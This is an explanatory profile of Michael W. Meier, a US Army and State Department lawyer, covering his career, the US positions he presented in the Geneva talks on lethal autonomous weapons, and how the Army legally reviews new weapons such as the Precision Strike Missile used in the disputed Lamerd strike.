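# Michael W. Meier: US Army and State Department Lawyer on the Law of War

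## Who is Michael Meier, and what posts has he held?

Michael W. Meier is an American lawyer who has spent most of his career advising the US government on the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how armies may fight. He was a uniformed Army lawyer from 1986 to 2009 and a State Department attorney from 2009 to 2016. He then returned to the Army as a civilian and advised its top lawyer on the law of war until 2023. Since then he has taught and consulted.

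Two of these jobs bear on autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets on their own. At the State Department, Meier headed the US delegation to early expert meetings in Geneva on these weapons. The United States wanted the talks to look closely at how governments review new weapons, and Meier recommended such reviews to other countries. He later did this work himself at the Army, where he reviewed proposed new weapons for legality.

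### Some terms

The law of armed conflict is also called the law of war, a name common in the Pentagon, and international humanitarian law, the term diplomats and the Red Cross tend to use. It applies once fighting has started and covers matters such as whom a force may attack, which weapons it may use and how it must treat prisoners. Separate rules govern whether a country may go to war.

A judge advocate is a uniformed military lawyer, and the Army's most senior one is the Judge Advocate General. Attorneys in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser advise American diplomats on treaties and other international law. Meier worked in that office on political-military affairs, which means arms sales, weapons treaties and the law on military operations abroad.

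The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose member states meet in Geneva to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Each of its protocols covers a particular kind of weapon. As Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* explained, a new protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, and any addition needs consensus. A determined minority can therefore block a protocol that most member states would accept.

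Since 2014, CCW members have also discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are broadly weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, though governments dispute the definition. Before a military fields a weapon, a lawyer gives a formal opinion, called a legal review, on whether the weapon and its intended use are lawful.

### The order of the posts

| Years | Post | Status |
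|---|---|---|
| 1986 to August 2009 | Judge advocate, US Army | In uniform; retired as a colonel |
| June 2009 to June 2016 | Attorney-adviser for political-military affairs, State Department | Civilian |
| 2016 to 2023 | Special Assistant to the Army Judge Advocate General for Law of War Matters | Civilian |
| Since 2023 | Teaching and consulting | Outside government |

Meier, a retired colonel, served as the Army's Special Assistant on the law of war as a civilian. He came to that post from the State Department, seven years after leaving the military.

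Most of these dates come from short biographies on the websites of places where Meier has taught or published. The subject usually supplies such biographies, and some are out of date. Georgetown Law, for example, still lists him as the Army's current adviser. The dates agree across the biographies, including Just Security's *Michael W. Meier*, but this is weak confirmation if he supplied them all. Government and United Nations documents are better evidence for several of the posts.

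Meier started at the State Department in June 2009 and retired from the Army that August. None of the biographies explains the overlap. Officers often begin a civilian job while using up leave at the end of their service, and Meier may have done the same.

### In uniform, 1986 to 2009

Georgetown Law lists five of his Army assignments without dates. The list seems to run from latest to earliest, which would make Bosnia the earliest. He was deputy staff judge advocate there for Multi-National Division (North) in Tuzla, the American-led part of the NATO peacekeeping force deployed after the 1992–1995 war. He held the same title in the 25th Infantry Division (Light) in Hawaii. He was also staff judge advocate of US Army South, the Army's headquarters for Latin America and the Caribbean.

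A staff judge advocate is a commander's chief lawyer and runs the command's legal office, which the deputy helps manage. On deployment, such an office advises on detention and the use of force, but much of the work at a home base has little to do with war. Meier later held the top legal job at Fort Carson, an Army post in Colorado. The legal office there now has branches for civil law, claims, legal assistance and military justice, according to Fort Carson's *Civil Law* page. Soldiers and their families go there for wills and powers of attorney, according to the post's *Legal Assistance* page.

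His job in Washington was closer to his later career. Meier served on the legal staff of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officer and the president's main military adviser, first as a deputy legal counsel and then as the principal deputy. According to an author's note in The Army Lawyer's *Department of the Army Pamphlet 27-50-412* (2007), his portfolio was the law of armed conflict and detainee operations. Detention was then a subject of constant litigation. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires humane treatment of prisoners, applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

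By September 2007 Meier was the staff judge advocate at Fort Carson. The Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney Delivers Remarks at Fort Carson JAG Corps Regimental Ball* (2008) confirms that he held the post a year later, with the rank of colonel. In the speech, Troy Eid, then the chief federal prosecutor in Colorado, congratulated "Colonel Meier" and the legal office. Eid had appointed some military lawyers as special assistant prosecutors, and he read out a message from the federal court in Denver praising the way the two offices handled the Fort Carson caseload. Praise at a regimental ball is not a measure of performance.

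Meier has a business degree from Midwestern State University and a law degree from St. Mary's University. He also has a master of laws in taxation from Georgetown, another in military law from the Army's law school, and a master's in strategic studies from the Army War College.

### At the State Department, 2009 to 2016

At the State Department, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Mr Michael W. Meier*, he was the primary legal adviser to the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses American companies to sell weapons and military services abroad. He also advised on how the law of armed conflict applied to US military operations, though no biography names a particular operation. He took part in the government's continuing dialogue with the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that visits prisoners of war and promotes the Geneva Conventions.

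Georgetown Law also lists four treaties in Meier's portfolio: the Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the CCW and the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States has not joined the first two, so on those Meier was advising a government that had to deal with allies that had.

Governments negotiated and completed the Arms Trade Treaty while Meier was at the State Department. It sets common legal standards for international sales of conventional arms. In 2009, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the United States would support negotiations. On October 30 of that year, 153 countries voted at the United Nations to go ahead, with 19 abstaining and only Zimbabwe against, according to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Trade Treaty* page. A negotiating conference in July 2012 ended without an agreed text after the United States and others asked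 for more time. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in April 2013, and the Stimson Center's *First Formal Arms Trade Treaty Preparatory Meeting* lists the United States among its 130 signatories.

Meier served on the US delegation that negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, according to *Michael W. Meier*, a biography on Articles of War, the law-of-war blog of the US Military Academy at West Point. Export licensing was already part of his daily work, which probably helps explain why he was on the delegation. His contribution to the text is not public. American critics feared that the treaty would restrict gun ownership at home. Thomas Countryman, who negotiated for the United States, replied in the Arms Control Association's *Advancing the Arms Trade Treaty* that it was a trade regulation treaty, under which weapons should meet minimum standards before they enter international commerce, and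 that it created no body with power over American gun laws.

### Ten years in the CCW

Meier began working in the CCW before he joined the State Department. On November 13, 2014, he gave the opening statement for the United States at the convention's annual meeting, where the United Nations (2014) listed him as head of delegation. In that speech, *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Meier (2014) said this was his tenth year of taking part, though he had been at the State Department for only five.

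In the earlier years, Meier worked for the Joint Chiefs. The United Nations (2004) listed him at that November's meeting as a lieutenant colonel and deputy legal counsel to the Chairman. The United Nations' *List of Participants* (2005) gives his rank as colonel, and the United Nations' *List of Participants* (2006) gives his post as principal deputy. When the members met in November 2007, Meier was at Fort Carson, and the United Nations (2007) listed a Marine officer, John Havranek, as the delegate from the Chairman's legal office. The "tenth year" is therefore counted from around 2004, though his attendance was not continuous. By February 2011 he was back as a civilian, one of eleven Americans whom the United Nations (2011) listed at a session of the CCW's expert group.

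Meier told the 2014 meeting that he had taken part in the negotiations on cluster munitions and on "mines other than anti-personnel mines", which are mainly the larger mines that soldiers lay against vehicles. Such a mine can remain in a road long after a war and destroy a bus or an aid truck. The United States wanted a binding CCW protocol on these mines, but there was still none by 2014. Meier repeated that preference and asked the members to keep the subject on the agenda.

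The cluster munitions talks failed. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area, and some of these fail to go off and can kill civilians decades later. In 2008 a group of countries had concluded the Convention on Cluster Munitions, often called the Oslo Convention, which bans most such weapons. The major producers did not join, and the CCW talks were an attempt to bind them to less strict rules. The final draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, restricted newer ones, and let countries delay some restrictions for twelve years.

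Phillip Spector headed the US delegation at the decisive conference in November 2011. In *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (2011), he argued that countries holding 85 to 90 percent of the world's stockpiles could not join the Oslo Convention, so the proposed protocol was the only chance of putting them under binding rules. The 1980 cutoff alone would have covered more than 2 million of the about 6 million cluster munitions in the US stockpile.

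Opponents thought the offer was worth little. One diplomat from an Oslo country told Arms Control Today that banning such old weapons would help civilians only if someone meant to use them. Steffen Kongstad of Norway said that 90 percent of the victims were civilians, whatever the age of the weapon. Alexander Kmentt of Austria objected that the Oslo countries would in effect be approving the continued use of newer models. Several people at the conference also pointed out that American policy already met or exceeded the draft's requirements. Pakistan, a producer, disliked the cutoff for the opposite reason and called it arbitrary and discriminatory.

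Spector and his critics could both have been right, because the draft was weak compared with the Oslo Convention but was also the only binding limit that the countries with big stockpiles were ready to discuss. The forum worked by consensus, so the draft could fail without anyone settling the disagreement. It fell on the last day, when more than 50 of the 114 members spoke against it. Meier worked on these negotiations as a government lawyer, but Spector made the public arguments, so they are evidence of the US position rather than of Meier's own views. Three years later Meier was speaking on LAWS in the same forum, which still worked by consensus.

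### The Army's civilian adviser, 2016 to 2023

As Special Assistant, Meier was the senior civilian adviser to the Army's Judge Advocate General on the law of armed conflict. The post is a standing one. The law professor Geoffrey Corn (2022) lists the same title in his curriculum vitae for 2004 to 2005.

This office advised on questions for the whole Army, whereas Fort Carson and similar posts deal with one command at a time. Southwestern Law School's *Michael W. Meier*, written while he held the job, best describes the office's duties under him. He advised on legal and policy questions about the law of armed conflict and reviewed proposed weapons and weapons systems. He also helped with detainee and prisoner-of-war affairs, a field he knew from the Joint Chiefs.

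He also sat on the Defense Department's Law of War Working Group. Dick Jackson, Eric Jensen and Robert Matsuishi describe some of the group's work in a 2007 article in The Army Lawyer. Department policy required American forces to follow the law of war in every armed conflict, "however such conflicts are characterized", and military lawyers were unsure what that meant in practice. The group worked through the question in meetings over two years, and used some of them to draft a law-of-war manual for the whole department. The department published the first edition in 2015, before Meier became Special Assistant.

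### Since 2023

Meier retired from the Army post in 2023. He has since taught law, mainly at Georgetown, and become an associate fellow of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains officials and officers.

Meier is also a consultant "with organizations such as Open AI and the Institute ...", according to his Articles of War biography. OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT, and the institute, whose correct name is the Institute for Defense Analyses, is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. The biography gives no dates for either consultancy and doesn't describe the work. His other biographies don't mention either client, including the one at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which is recent enough to mention a textbook from July 2026. It is not public whether either job had anything to do with weapons.

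## What did he argue for the United States in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons?

Between 2014 and 2016, Meier, speaking for the United States, told the other members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that it was too early to decide where the talks on lethal autonomous weapons should lead. In the meantime, he argued, governments should agree on good practice for reviewing new weapons. Officials in Washington normally settle such statements before a delegate reads them out, so they are much better evidence of American policy than of Meier's own views.

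Two of his later biographies call him head of the US delegation to the expert meetings on LAWS. Meier told a 2016 round table in Sanremo, Italy, that he had led the delegation for the past three years (discussion published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL, 2022). Three years would cover all the informal meetings, which took place in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The transcripts show him giving the American opening statement in 2015 and 2016.

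At these meetings, invited experts gave talks and governments responded, but nobody could adopt a binding rule. Attendance still grew, from 87 states in 2014 to 94 in 2016, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016). Mary Wareham wrote the report for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. It covers the 2016 meeting in detail, from the perspective of people who disagreed with the American delegation.

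### November 2014: too early to choose an outcome

At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2014, Meier asked for at least five more days of informal talks the following year. He said it was too early to decide what the talks should lead to, because the technology was still in the future and the members had just begun to discuss it.

Although the United States thought it too early for a treaty, Meier recommended discussing how states evaluate new weapons. He said that discussing these reviews could bring out the fundamental issues and guide any country considering a new weapon. He suggested that the members might produce a set of best practices to adopt by consensus at the 2016 Review Conference. CCW members hold these larger conferences about every five years to set the next round of work.

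### April 2015: future weapons and the Pentagon's directive

The next spring, in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Meier (2015) said that the subject was future weapons. The members had agreed on a mandate to discuss "emerging technologies". Drones fell outside that mandate because human pilots fly them remotely, and other existing weapons fell outside it too.

He then described DoD Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which he said "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS. Under the directive, anyone in the department who wants to develop such a weapon needs approval from senior officials and has to meet technical criteria, on top of the normal rules for buying weapons. The extra steps are meant to make failures less likely and less harmful, especially those in which a weapon attacks something its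 operators did not intend, and to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Groups that wanted a ban found this far too slow. On the last day of the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2015) told governments "don't go slow and don't aim low" and argued that the technology was already well ahead of the diplomacy.

### April 2016: which weapons count

The 2016 opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, was the fullest of the three. Meier (2016) named some of the existing weapons that the United States wanted left out: homing torpedoes, systems that operate in cyberspace, and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis. Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, and Aegis does a similar job aboard warships. Both have modes in which a computer chooses and fires at incoming targets while the crew supervises.

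Meier argued that delegations meant different things by autonomous weapons. Some meant machines that could teach themselves, while others used the term so broadly that it included fairly simple computer-aided weapons already in service. The United States therefore wanted a clearer common understanding of the scope, but not yet a formal definition.

The definition matters because a future rule on LAWS would not apply to anything on the excluded list. The International Committee of the Red Cross used a different definition, reprinted in the Sanremo volume, that covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Its plain wording could include an air-defense system in automatic mode. The British delegation agreed with the Americans on existing systems and added that it was too soon to ban something nobody could define.

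If everyone agreed that LAWS did not exist, Egypt's delegate asked in response, what was the difficulty in banning them in advance, and why have national policies on weapons that nobody had? To the extent that the United States answered, it pointed to the benefits of autonomy. At Sanremo, Meier said that homing munitions already let forces hit military targets with less risk to civilians, and he cited Aegis as a case where autonomy had been useful under human supervision. He had excluded these weapons from the talks in Geneva. A government can consistently cite today's autonomy as a reason not to ban tomorrow's, but the evidence came from systems with much narrower tasks than the ones in dispute.

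### Human judgment or human control

Many delegations discussed the human role as "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, told the 2016 meeting that this required predictable, reliable technology and a user with accurate information about the objective and the setting. He said a person should also be able to judge and act in time, and somebody should be accountable.

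Meier said that many delegations and experts had called the phrase "meaningful human control" subjective and therefore difficult to understand. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive. He argued that people decide what a weapon will do when they design and deploy it, as well as when they decide to engage a target, so a standard for human involvement should cover all of these stages.

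Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on these meetings, objected that the United States had not made clear how much judgment an individual attack would need. The delegation argued that there was no "one size fits all" standard and that policy had to stay flexible. That is a fair point about weapons as different as a torpedo and a drone swarm, but it also means that "appropriate" in the American phrase is no less subjective than "meaningful" in the phrase it was supposed to replace.

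The Campaign wanted a human in control of every attack, while the American standard allowed much of the human judgment to come earlier, in the design of the weapon, the training of its crew and a commander's decision to send it out. Moyes, who wanted judgment and control together, said at Sanremo that this worried him because the law of armed conflict requires commanders to make certain judgments about each attack. If a weapon can operate over a wide area for a long time, one decision to launch it may cover so many strikes that the commander's judgment means very little.

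The meeting's recommendations compromised on "appropriate human involvement", which took "appropriate" from the American phrase and avoided both "judgment" and "control". Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the meeting, called this a rapprochement, while Wareham called the phrase awkward. The United States kept to its position. In its 2018 paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, it described the key issue as ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

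### What a comprehensive weapons review involves

Meier's main proposal in 2016 was that the Review Conference that December should start work on a non-binding document describing a "comprehensive weapons review process". The document would collect policy, technical, legal and operational best practices for states to consider. Two days later, the U.S. delegation explained in a separate statement that by a review process it meant "more than a legal review".

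At Sanremo, Meier said that engineers would have to show that an autonomous weapon was reliable and predictable before a lawyer could review whether it was lawful. He was answering a question about how anyone could assess a system that might behave in unforeseen ways, which he called a valid concern. He said engineers were still working out how to test such systems, and wondered whether that meant ten thousand tests or ten million.

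By then Meier worked for the Army, but he was describing the same national process that the delegation had presented in Geneva. Every American weapon passes through five phases, from establishing that the military needs it to operating and supporting it in the field. Boards of experts give extra scrutiny to weapons with critical safety functions. For weapons with certain autonomous functions, the directive adds two reviews by senior officials.

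Officials hold the first review before formal development begins, when only a design exists. They check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment. The system must complete an engagement within the time its commander intended, or break off and ask for human input. Designers have to reduce the chance of losing control of it, including through tampering, and plan realistic tests in which an adversary tries to interfere. A lawyer then writes a preliminary legal review.

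The second comes just before the weapon reaches the troops. The officials look at whether it passed those tests and how people will use it. This includes the controls, the doctrine, and whether the training teaches operators the system's limits as well as its abilities. A second legal review follows, while other weapons get only one. The three legal tests are the same as for any other weapon.

Blaise Cathcart, then Canada's top military lawyer, told the same panel that his country, by contrast, kept its policy review separate from the legal one and ran the two in parallel.

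Meier also published on the subject under his own name. His article, "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (Laws): Conducting a Comprehensive Weapons Review", is one of thirteen on autonomous weapons listed on the contents page of Temple International & Comparative Law Journal's *Volume 30, Number 1 (Spring 2016)*. The page is dated April 10, 2016, the day before he opened for the United States in Geneva, and the article's title uses the same term as the American proposal. He was still a State Department lawyer at the time. He also published a book chapter on LAWS in 2018.

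### The case against relying on reviews

The group Article 36 takes its name from the provision of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, that requires its parties to review new weapons. The group favored more and better reviews but opposed treating them as the answer to LAWS, and it gave delegates a briefing paper explaining why (Article 36, 2016).

Only a state considering acquiring an autonomous weapon will review it. It does so in private and does not have to publish the result or even reveal that a review took place. The people who might face the weapon have no say. Fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process. States with a process applied different bodies of law and interpreted them differently, so one government could approve a weapon that another would reject.

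The paper also argued that reviewers had no standard for the central question of how much human control a weapon needs, because international law had no clear rule on it. Reviewers look at one weapon at a time, while the concern about LAWS was a general shift of decisions from people to machines. A series of individually reasonable approvals could bring about that shift without any government having decided on it. Review teams were small and made up mostly of lawyers, and Article 36 thought it wrong to leave the future of warfare to them.

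Several governments also had doubts. China saw some value in weapons reviews but pointed to their deficiencies as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". Brazil questioned whether rules written for human beings could apply to machines. Zambia said reviews were not sufficient and that a ban had to be considered. The Red Cross, which has promoted weapons reviews for years, said that states could not leave such fundamental questions to reviews alone.

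India asked the states that conduct weapons reviews how many weapons they had ever rejected. Meier gave a partial answer when asked a similar question at Sanremo. He said it would be a disservice to everyone to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a weapon and then find it unlawful, so the American process brings lawyers and other specialists together early enough to fix the problems first. This is a sensible way to buy weapons, but it also makes the system hard to judge from outside, because a review that works well and a review that approves everything would both produce no rejections.

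Meier had answered the broader objection in his opening statement. A best-practice document "would not endorse the development of LAWS", he said, but would help states already considering such weapons to review them thoroughly. It would also make reviews of any weapon more consistent and raise their quality in every country. The members could achieve it soon, as an interim step, while they continued to discuss what LAWS were. The Netherlands similarly suggested a guide to best practices, but wanted it to include meaningful human control.

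This reply answers only part of the criticism. If few states review their weapons and many do it badly, a good guide would help, and a process that includes engineers and testers is better than the one Article 36 described. But the reply leaves open the complaint that each state would still decide for itself, in secret, how much autonomy was too much, which a non-binding document could not change. Article 36 also feared that even an interim step would take up the time and resources needed for a treaty.

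At Sanremo, Moyes suggested a way to combine an international standard with national weapons reviews. States would agree on a standard of human judgment and control, and each would then have to review its new weapons against it, with flexible guidance on how to do so. That would have kept most of what Meier was proposing, but the United States was not offering an agreed international standard.

### What became of the proposal

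The April 2016 meeting recommended that the Review Conference consider setting up a formal Group of Governmental Experts to look at "possible recommendations on options", rather than adopting the American idea as its plan. The text kept a mention of weapons reviews, but India accepted it only after the chair added the words "in the context of LAWS". The Review Conference created the group in December 2016. Meier had left the State Department that June, and other officials continued the argument. The U.S. delegation's *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) lists a March 2019 American statement on how the United States assesses weapons.

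In 2019 the CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles on LAWS. One repeats, almost word for word, the duty in Additional Protocol I to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Another calls for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. Together they outline what Meier had asked for, but without detailed guidance on how a government should do it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had objected to the draft principles that March. In *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), she called them an inadequate response to the dangers.

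In September 2026, the expert group held its last session before the next Review Conference and adopted a much weakened report. American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards cut from the text on the final day, according to a Washington Post story that Tan (2026) summarized for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The cuts included requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that a human review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country sent about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post relied on three unnamed people and documents it had seen.

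If the report is right, the American position has moved. In 2016 the delegation told the same forum that ensuring a weapon was "sufficiently predictable and reliable" was particularly important when the weapon had autonomous functions. Tan noted that several provisions in the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 resemble the ones cut in Geneva. A government can apply a standard at home that it does not want in an international text, but the domestic standard is also under revision. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September the administration had not published a new version.

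The Seventh Review Conference met in November 2026. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a large majority of the members in favor of binding rules. Under one proposal, they would have negotiated a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text was cut back during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

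Magnus Løvold, who clearly sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, blames both countries. But the specific objections he reports from the final hours came from Russia, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also named Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. The American role in November is less well documented than the one in September. The talks will continue until 2028, still by consensus.

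## How does he say a new weapon should be reviewed for legality?

Meier says a lawyer should ask three questions about a new weapon before the Army signs the first production contract. Does a specific rule prohibit it? Is its intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering far out of proportion to the military need? Is it inherently indiscriminate? If the answer to all three is no, the weapon is lawful, but the lawyer may still recommend limits on where and how soldiers use it.

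Meier explained the Army's review procedure in April 2026 in *“Precision Strike Missiles” (PrSMs) in Iran War*, a Just Security article about a new American missile. He had been responsible for the Army's legal reviews as Special Assistant, but he had since left the government and was giving his own opinion. The Army's procedure is narrower than the comprehensive weapons review he had promoted in Geneva.

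### Why the United States reviews weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, member countries must check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a country first studies the weapon. It also covers new "means" and "methods" of warfare, which can include targeting equipment and ways of fighting.

The United States has not joined the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the duty arguably applies to every country anyway, but the Defense Department disagrees. Customary international law can bind a country without a treaty, but only if enough countries follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The department says there is too little evidence of this for weapons reviews. Meier reported the disagreement without taking a side.

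Russell Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, also sees problems with the argument from custom, partly because so few of the protocol's more than 170 members are known to review their weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) found another basis for a duty in the Geneva Conventions, which require countries to "respect and ensure respect" for their rules. He argues that a country cannot do this without checking a weapon before its forces use it. If he is right, the United States has a legal duty to review weapons before fielding them, though not the wider duty in Article 36.

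American policy has required reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol. Meier credits the system to W. Hays Parks, a former colleague. Each military service has its own rules, and the Army's are in Army Regulation 27-53. The current version, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), also applies to weapons bought off the shelf or rushed to the troops.

The regulation calls for an early review during research and development, generally before full-scale development begins. A final review must come before the Army awards the initial production contract, usually at a decision point called Milestone C. In an earlier post, *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2022), Meier wrote that only the review before fielding was required, though the early one "should" take place. Lawyers and developers sometimes also talk informally during the process.

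### From the request to the legal opinion

The office buying the weapon first sends a written request to the lawyer designated to review it. The request must describe the weapon, its intended use and the effects the office reasonably expects. It should include all the tests, computer models and laboratory studies that help predict those effects. The lawyer can ask for more information, but depends heavily on what the buyers and engineers have measured.

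Meier used the Precision Strike Missile to show what happens next. Lockheed Martin developed it for the Army to replace an older missile with a maximum range of 300 kilometers. The new missile has a range of at least 499 kilometers, and each launcher pod holds two instead of one. Its single warhead bursts just above the target and scatters small tungsten pellets. The program passed Milestone C on July 2, 2025, so the final legal review should have been finished by then.

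**Is it specifically prohibited?** The lawyer first checks whether the weapon belongs to a banned class, such as chemical weapons, biological weapons or blinding lasers. The United States can legally use other classes, including cluster munitions and incendiary weapons, but with restrictions. Meier found that the missile fell into neither group. It has one warhead and releases no smaller explosives, so the department's 2017 policy on cluster munitions does not apply.

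This answer covers only the current version. Meier noted reports that future versions may release bomblets or swarms of small attack drones. A version with bomblets would reopen the question of cluster munitions.

**Is it calculated to cause superfluous injury?** All weapons cause suffering, but a weapon fails this test if its normal use causes injuries that governments consider manifestly disproportionate to the military need. The lawyer considers that need, the weapon's design and intended use, and lawful weapons that do a similar job.

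Meier thought the missile would pass. The Army needed its longer range to hit targets such as air defenses, command posts and missile launchers deep in enemy territory, and it already had similar weapons. But he said the lawyer should check data on the wounds the pellets cause. That check matters because the need for a longer range does not by itself justify a particular kind of warhead.

**Is it inherently indiscriminate?** Forces must be able to direct a weapon at a military target with reasonable assurance. The law prohibits "blind" weapons and those whose effects are so random that they are about as likely to hit civilians as soldiers. It does not require the most accurate weapon available, or one that steers itself all the way to the target.

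Early reports gave the missile a "circular error probable" of less than one meter, which means about half the shots should land within that distance of the aim point. Meier concluded that the missile was lawful if the test data confirmed such figures.

That figure describes only where the missile arrives. Meier said the public information left unclear how far its pellets travel. If they travel far, he wrote, the reviewer might recommend against using the missile in populated areas. The Defense Department's law-of-war manual allows for such advice, including on training and rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire.

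Better information came that August from Airwars, a London nonprofit that investigates civilian deaths in war. *New US missile appears to have killed Iranian civilians* (Frankel, 2026) reported its study of a strike on the Iranian city of Lamerd, where Airwars believed the missile had been used. Airwars estimated that pellets had killed people up to 50 meters from the explosions and found damage about 170 meters away. Meier told Frankel that one would be "hard-pressed to find a reason" to use the missile in a densely populated area. This is consistent with his April article, because a weapon can pass all three tests and still be a bad choice for a city.

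Britain and Australia, which are also buying the missile, have both joined Additional Protocol I. Buchan notes that a buyer must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's or another country's. The British and Australian reviews may also cover more than the American one. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, lists a further test for the protocol's members, which is whether a weapon may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

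### The strike on Lamerd

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, three missiles exploded above a sports complex and two residential neighborhoods in Lamerd. Iranian officials said the missiles killed at least 21 civilians, including seven children. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, later announced that it had used the Precision Strike Missile in combat for the first time, but did not say where.

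In a statement that March, Central Command (CENTCOM, 2026) denied attacking Lamerd, saying that US forces had launched no strikes within 30 miles of the city that day. It added that the missile in one widely shared video looked about twice as long as the 13-foot American one and matched an Iranian cruise missile. Meier observed that the denial came with little supporting evidence and that some people were skeptical.

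Many weapons experts reject the official explanation. Six who examined the footage for BBC Verify disputed that the missile was Iranian, citing its appearance, its trajectory and the way it exploded, according to a BBC report archived by Airwars. Six experts also told Frankel they believed American missiles had hit the city. The Israeli military said it had struck nowhere that far south that day.

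Meier kept the legality of the missile separate from the legality of the attack, which can be unlawful even if the weapon is lawful. If American forces aimed at a sports hall and a school that had no military use, he wrote, they violated the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to direct their fire at military targets. An attack on a military target would also be unlawful if the civilian harm they expected was excessive compared with the military advantage.

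Meier said that if a flaw in the missile caused the strike, the Army should withdraw the missile until engineers had fixed and retested it. A defect would not necessarily make the attack a violation. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper submitted to the Geneva talks, says that mere accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of armed conflict, even when they kill civilians.

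In April, Meier cited another article reporting that Central Command was investigating Lamerd. But in May, Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that it was investigating only one case of American fire killing civilians, a strike on a school in Minab. An Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound stands near the Lamerd sites, but satellite images showed no damage to the compound. Frankel and Airwars found no reports of military deaths.

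In September a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out both the Minab and Lamerd strikes and that they were war crimes. The investigators said US forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict, and the mission cannot bring cases itself, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). In November the United States still denied the Lamerd strike, according to EconoTimes' *Airwars Lists 21 to 23 Civilian Deaths in Disputed Iran Strike*.

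The evidence that American missiles hit Lamerd is therefore much stronger than when Meier wrote his article. It does not show that the missile is an unlawful weapon, but it makes any advice a reviewer gave about populated areas more important.

### Missed reviews and secret ones

Army rules required a legal review of the missile, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it took place. Meier, who had run these reviews until three years earlier, wrote that he did not know. He also wrote that he knew "from experience" of new weapons that had reached the troops without a legal review. In those cases, the practice was to review the weapon once the lawyer found out about it.

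He did not say how often this happened or name any of the weapons. Late reviews fit awkwardly with his claim in the same article that the system had worked very well. A late review can prevent further use of an unlawful weapon, but soldiers may already have fired it. The procedure also depends on the buying office to ask for a review, which may be why some weapons are missed.

Meier defended keeping the reviews secret because they often contain companies' proprietary information and technical details that the military needs to protect. He also repeated Parks's argument that a proper review gives the government an immediate answer if something goes wrong on the battlefield and people question the weapon's legality.

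The two arguments conflict. After Lamerd, a secret review could reassure commanders, but the Army could not use it to answer questions from the public. Buchan also accepts the need for confidentiality, but says it encourages doubts about whether governments review weapons thoroughly, or at all. Some countries have begun to describe their procedures, and France has proposed that governments exchange information about them. The Army could go a little further by confirming that a particular weapon had passed its review and disclosing any limits on its use that would not help an enemy to know.

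### When the weapon is software

A lawyer who reviews a weapon assumes that soldiers will use much the same weapon. That is a fair assumption for a warhead full of pellets but a less safe one for an autonomous weapon, whose behavior can change with a software update.

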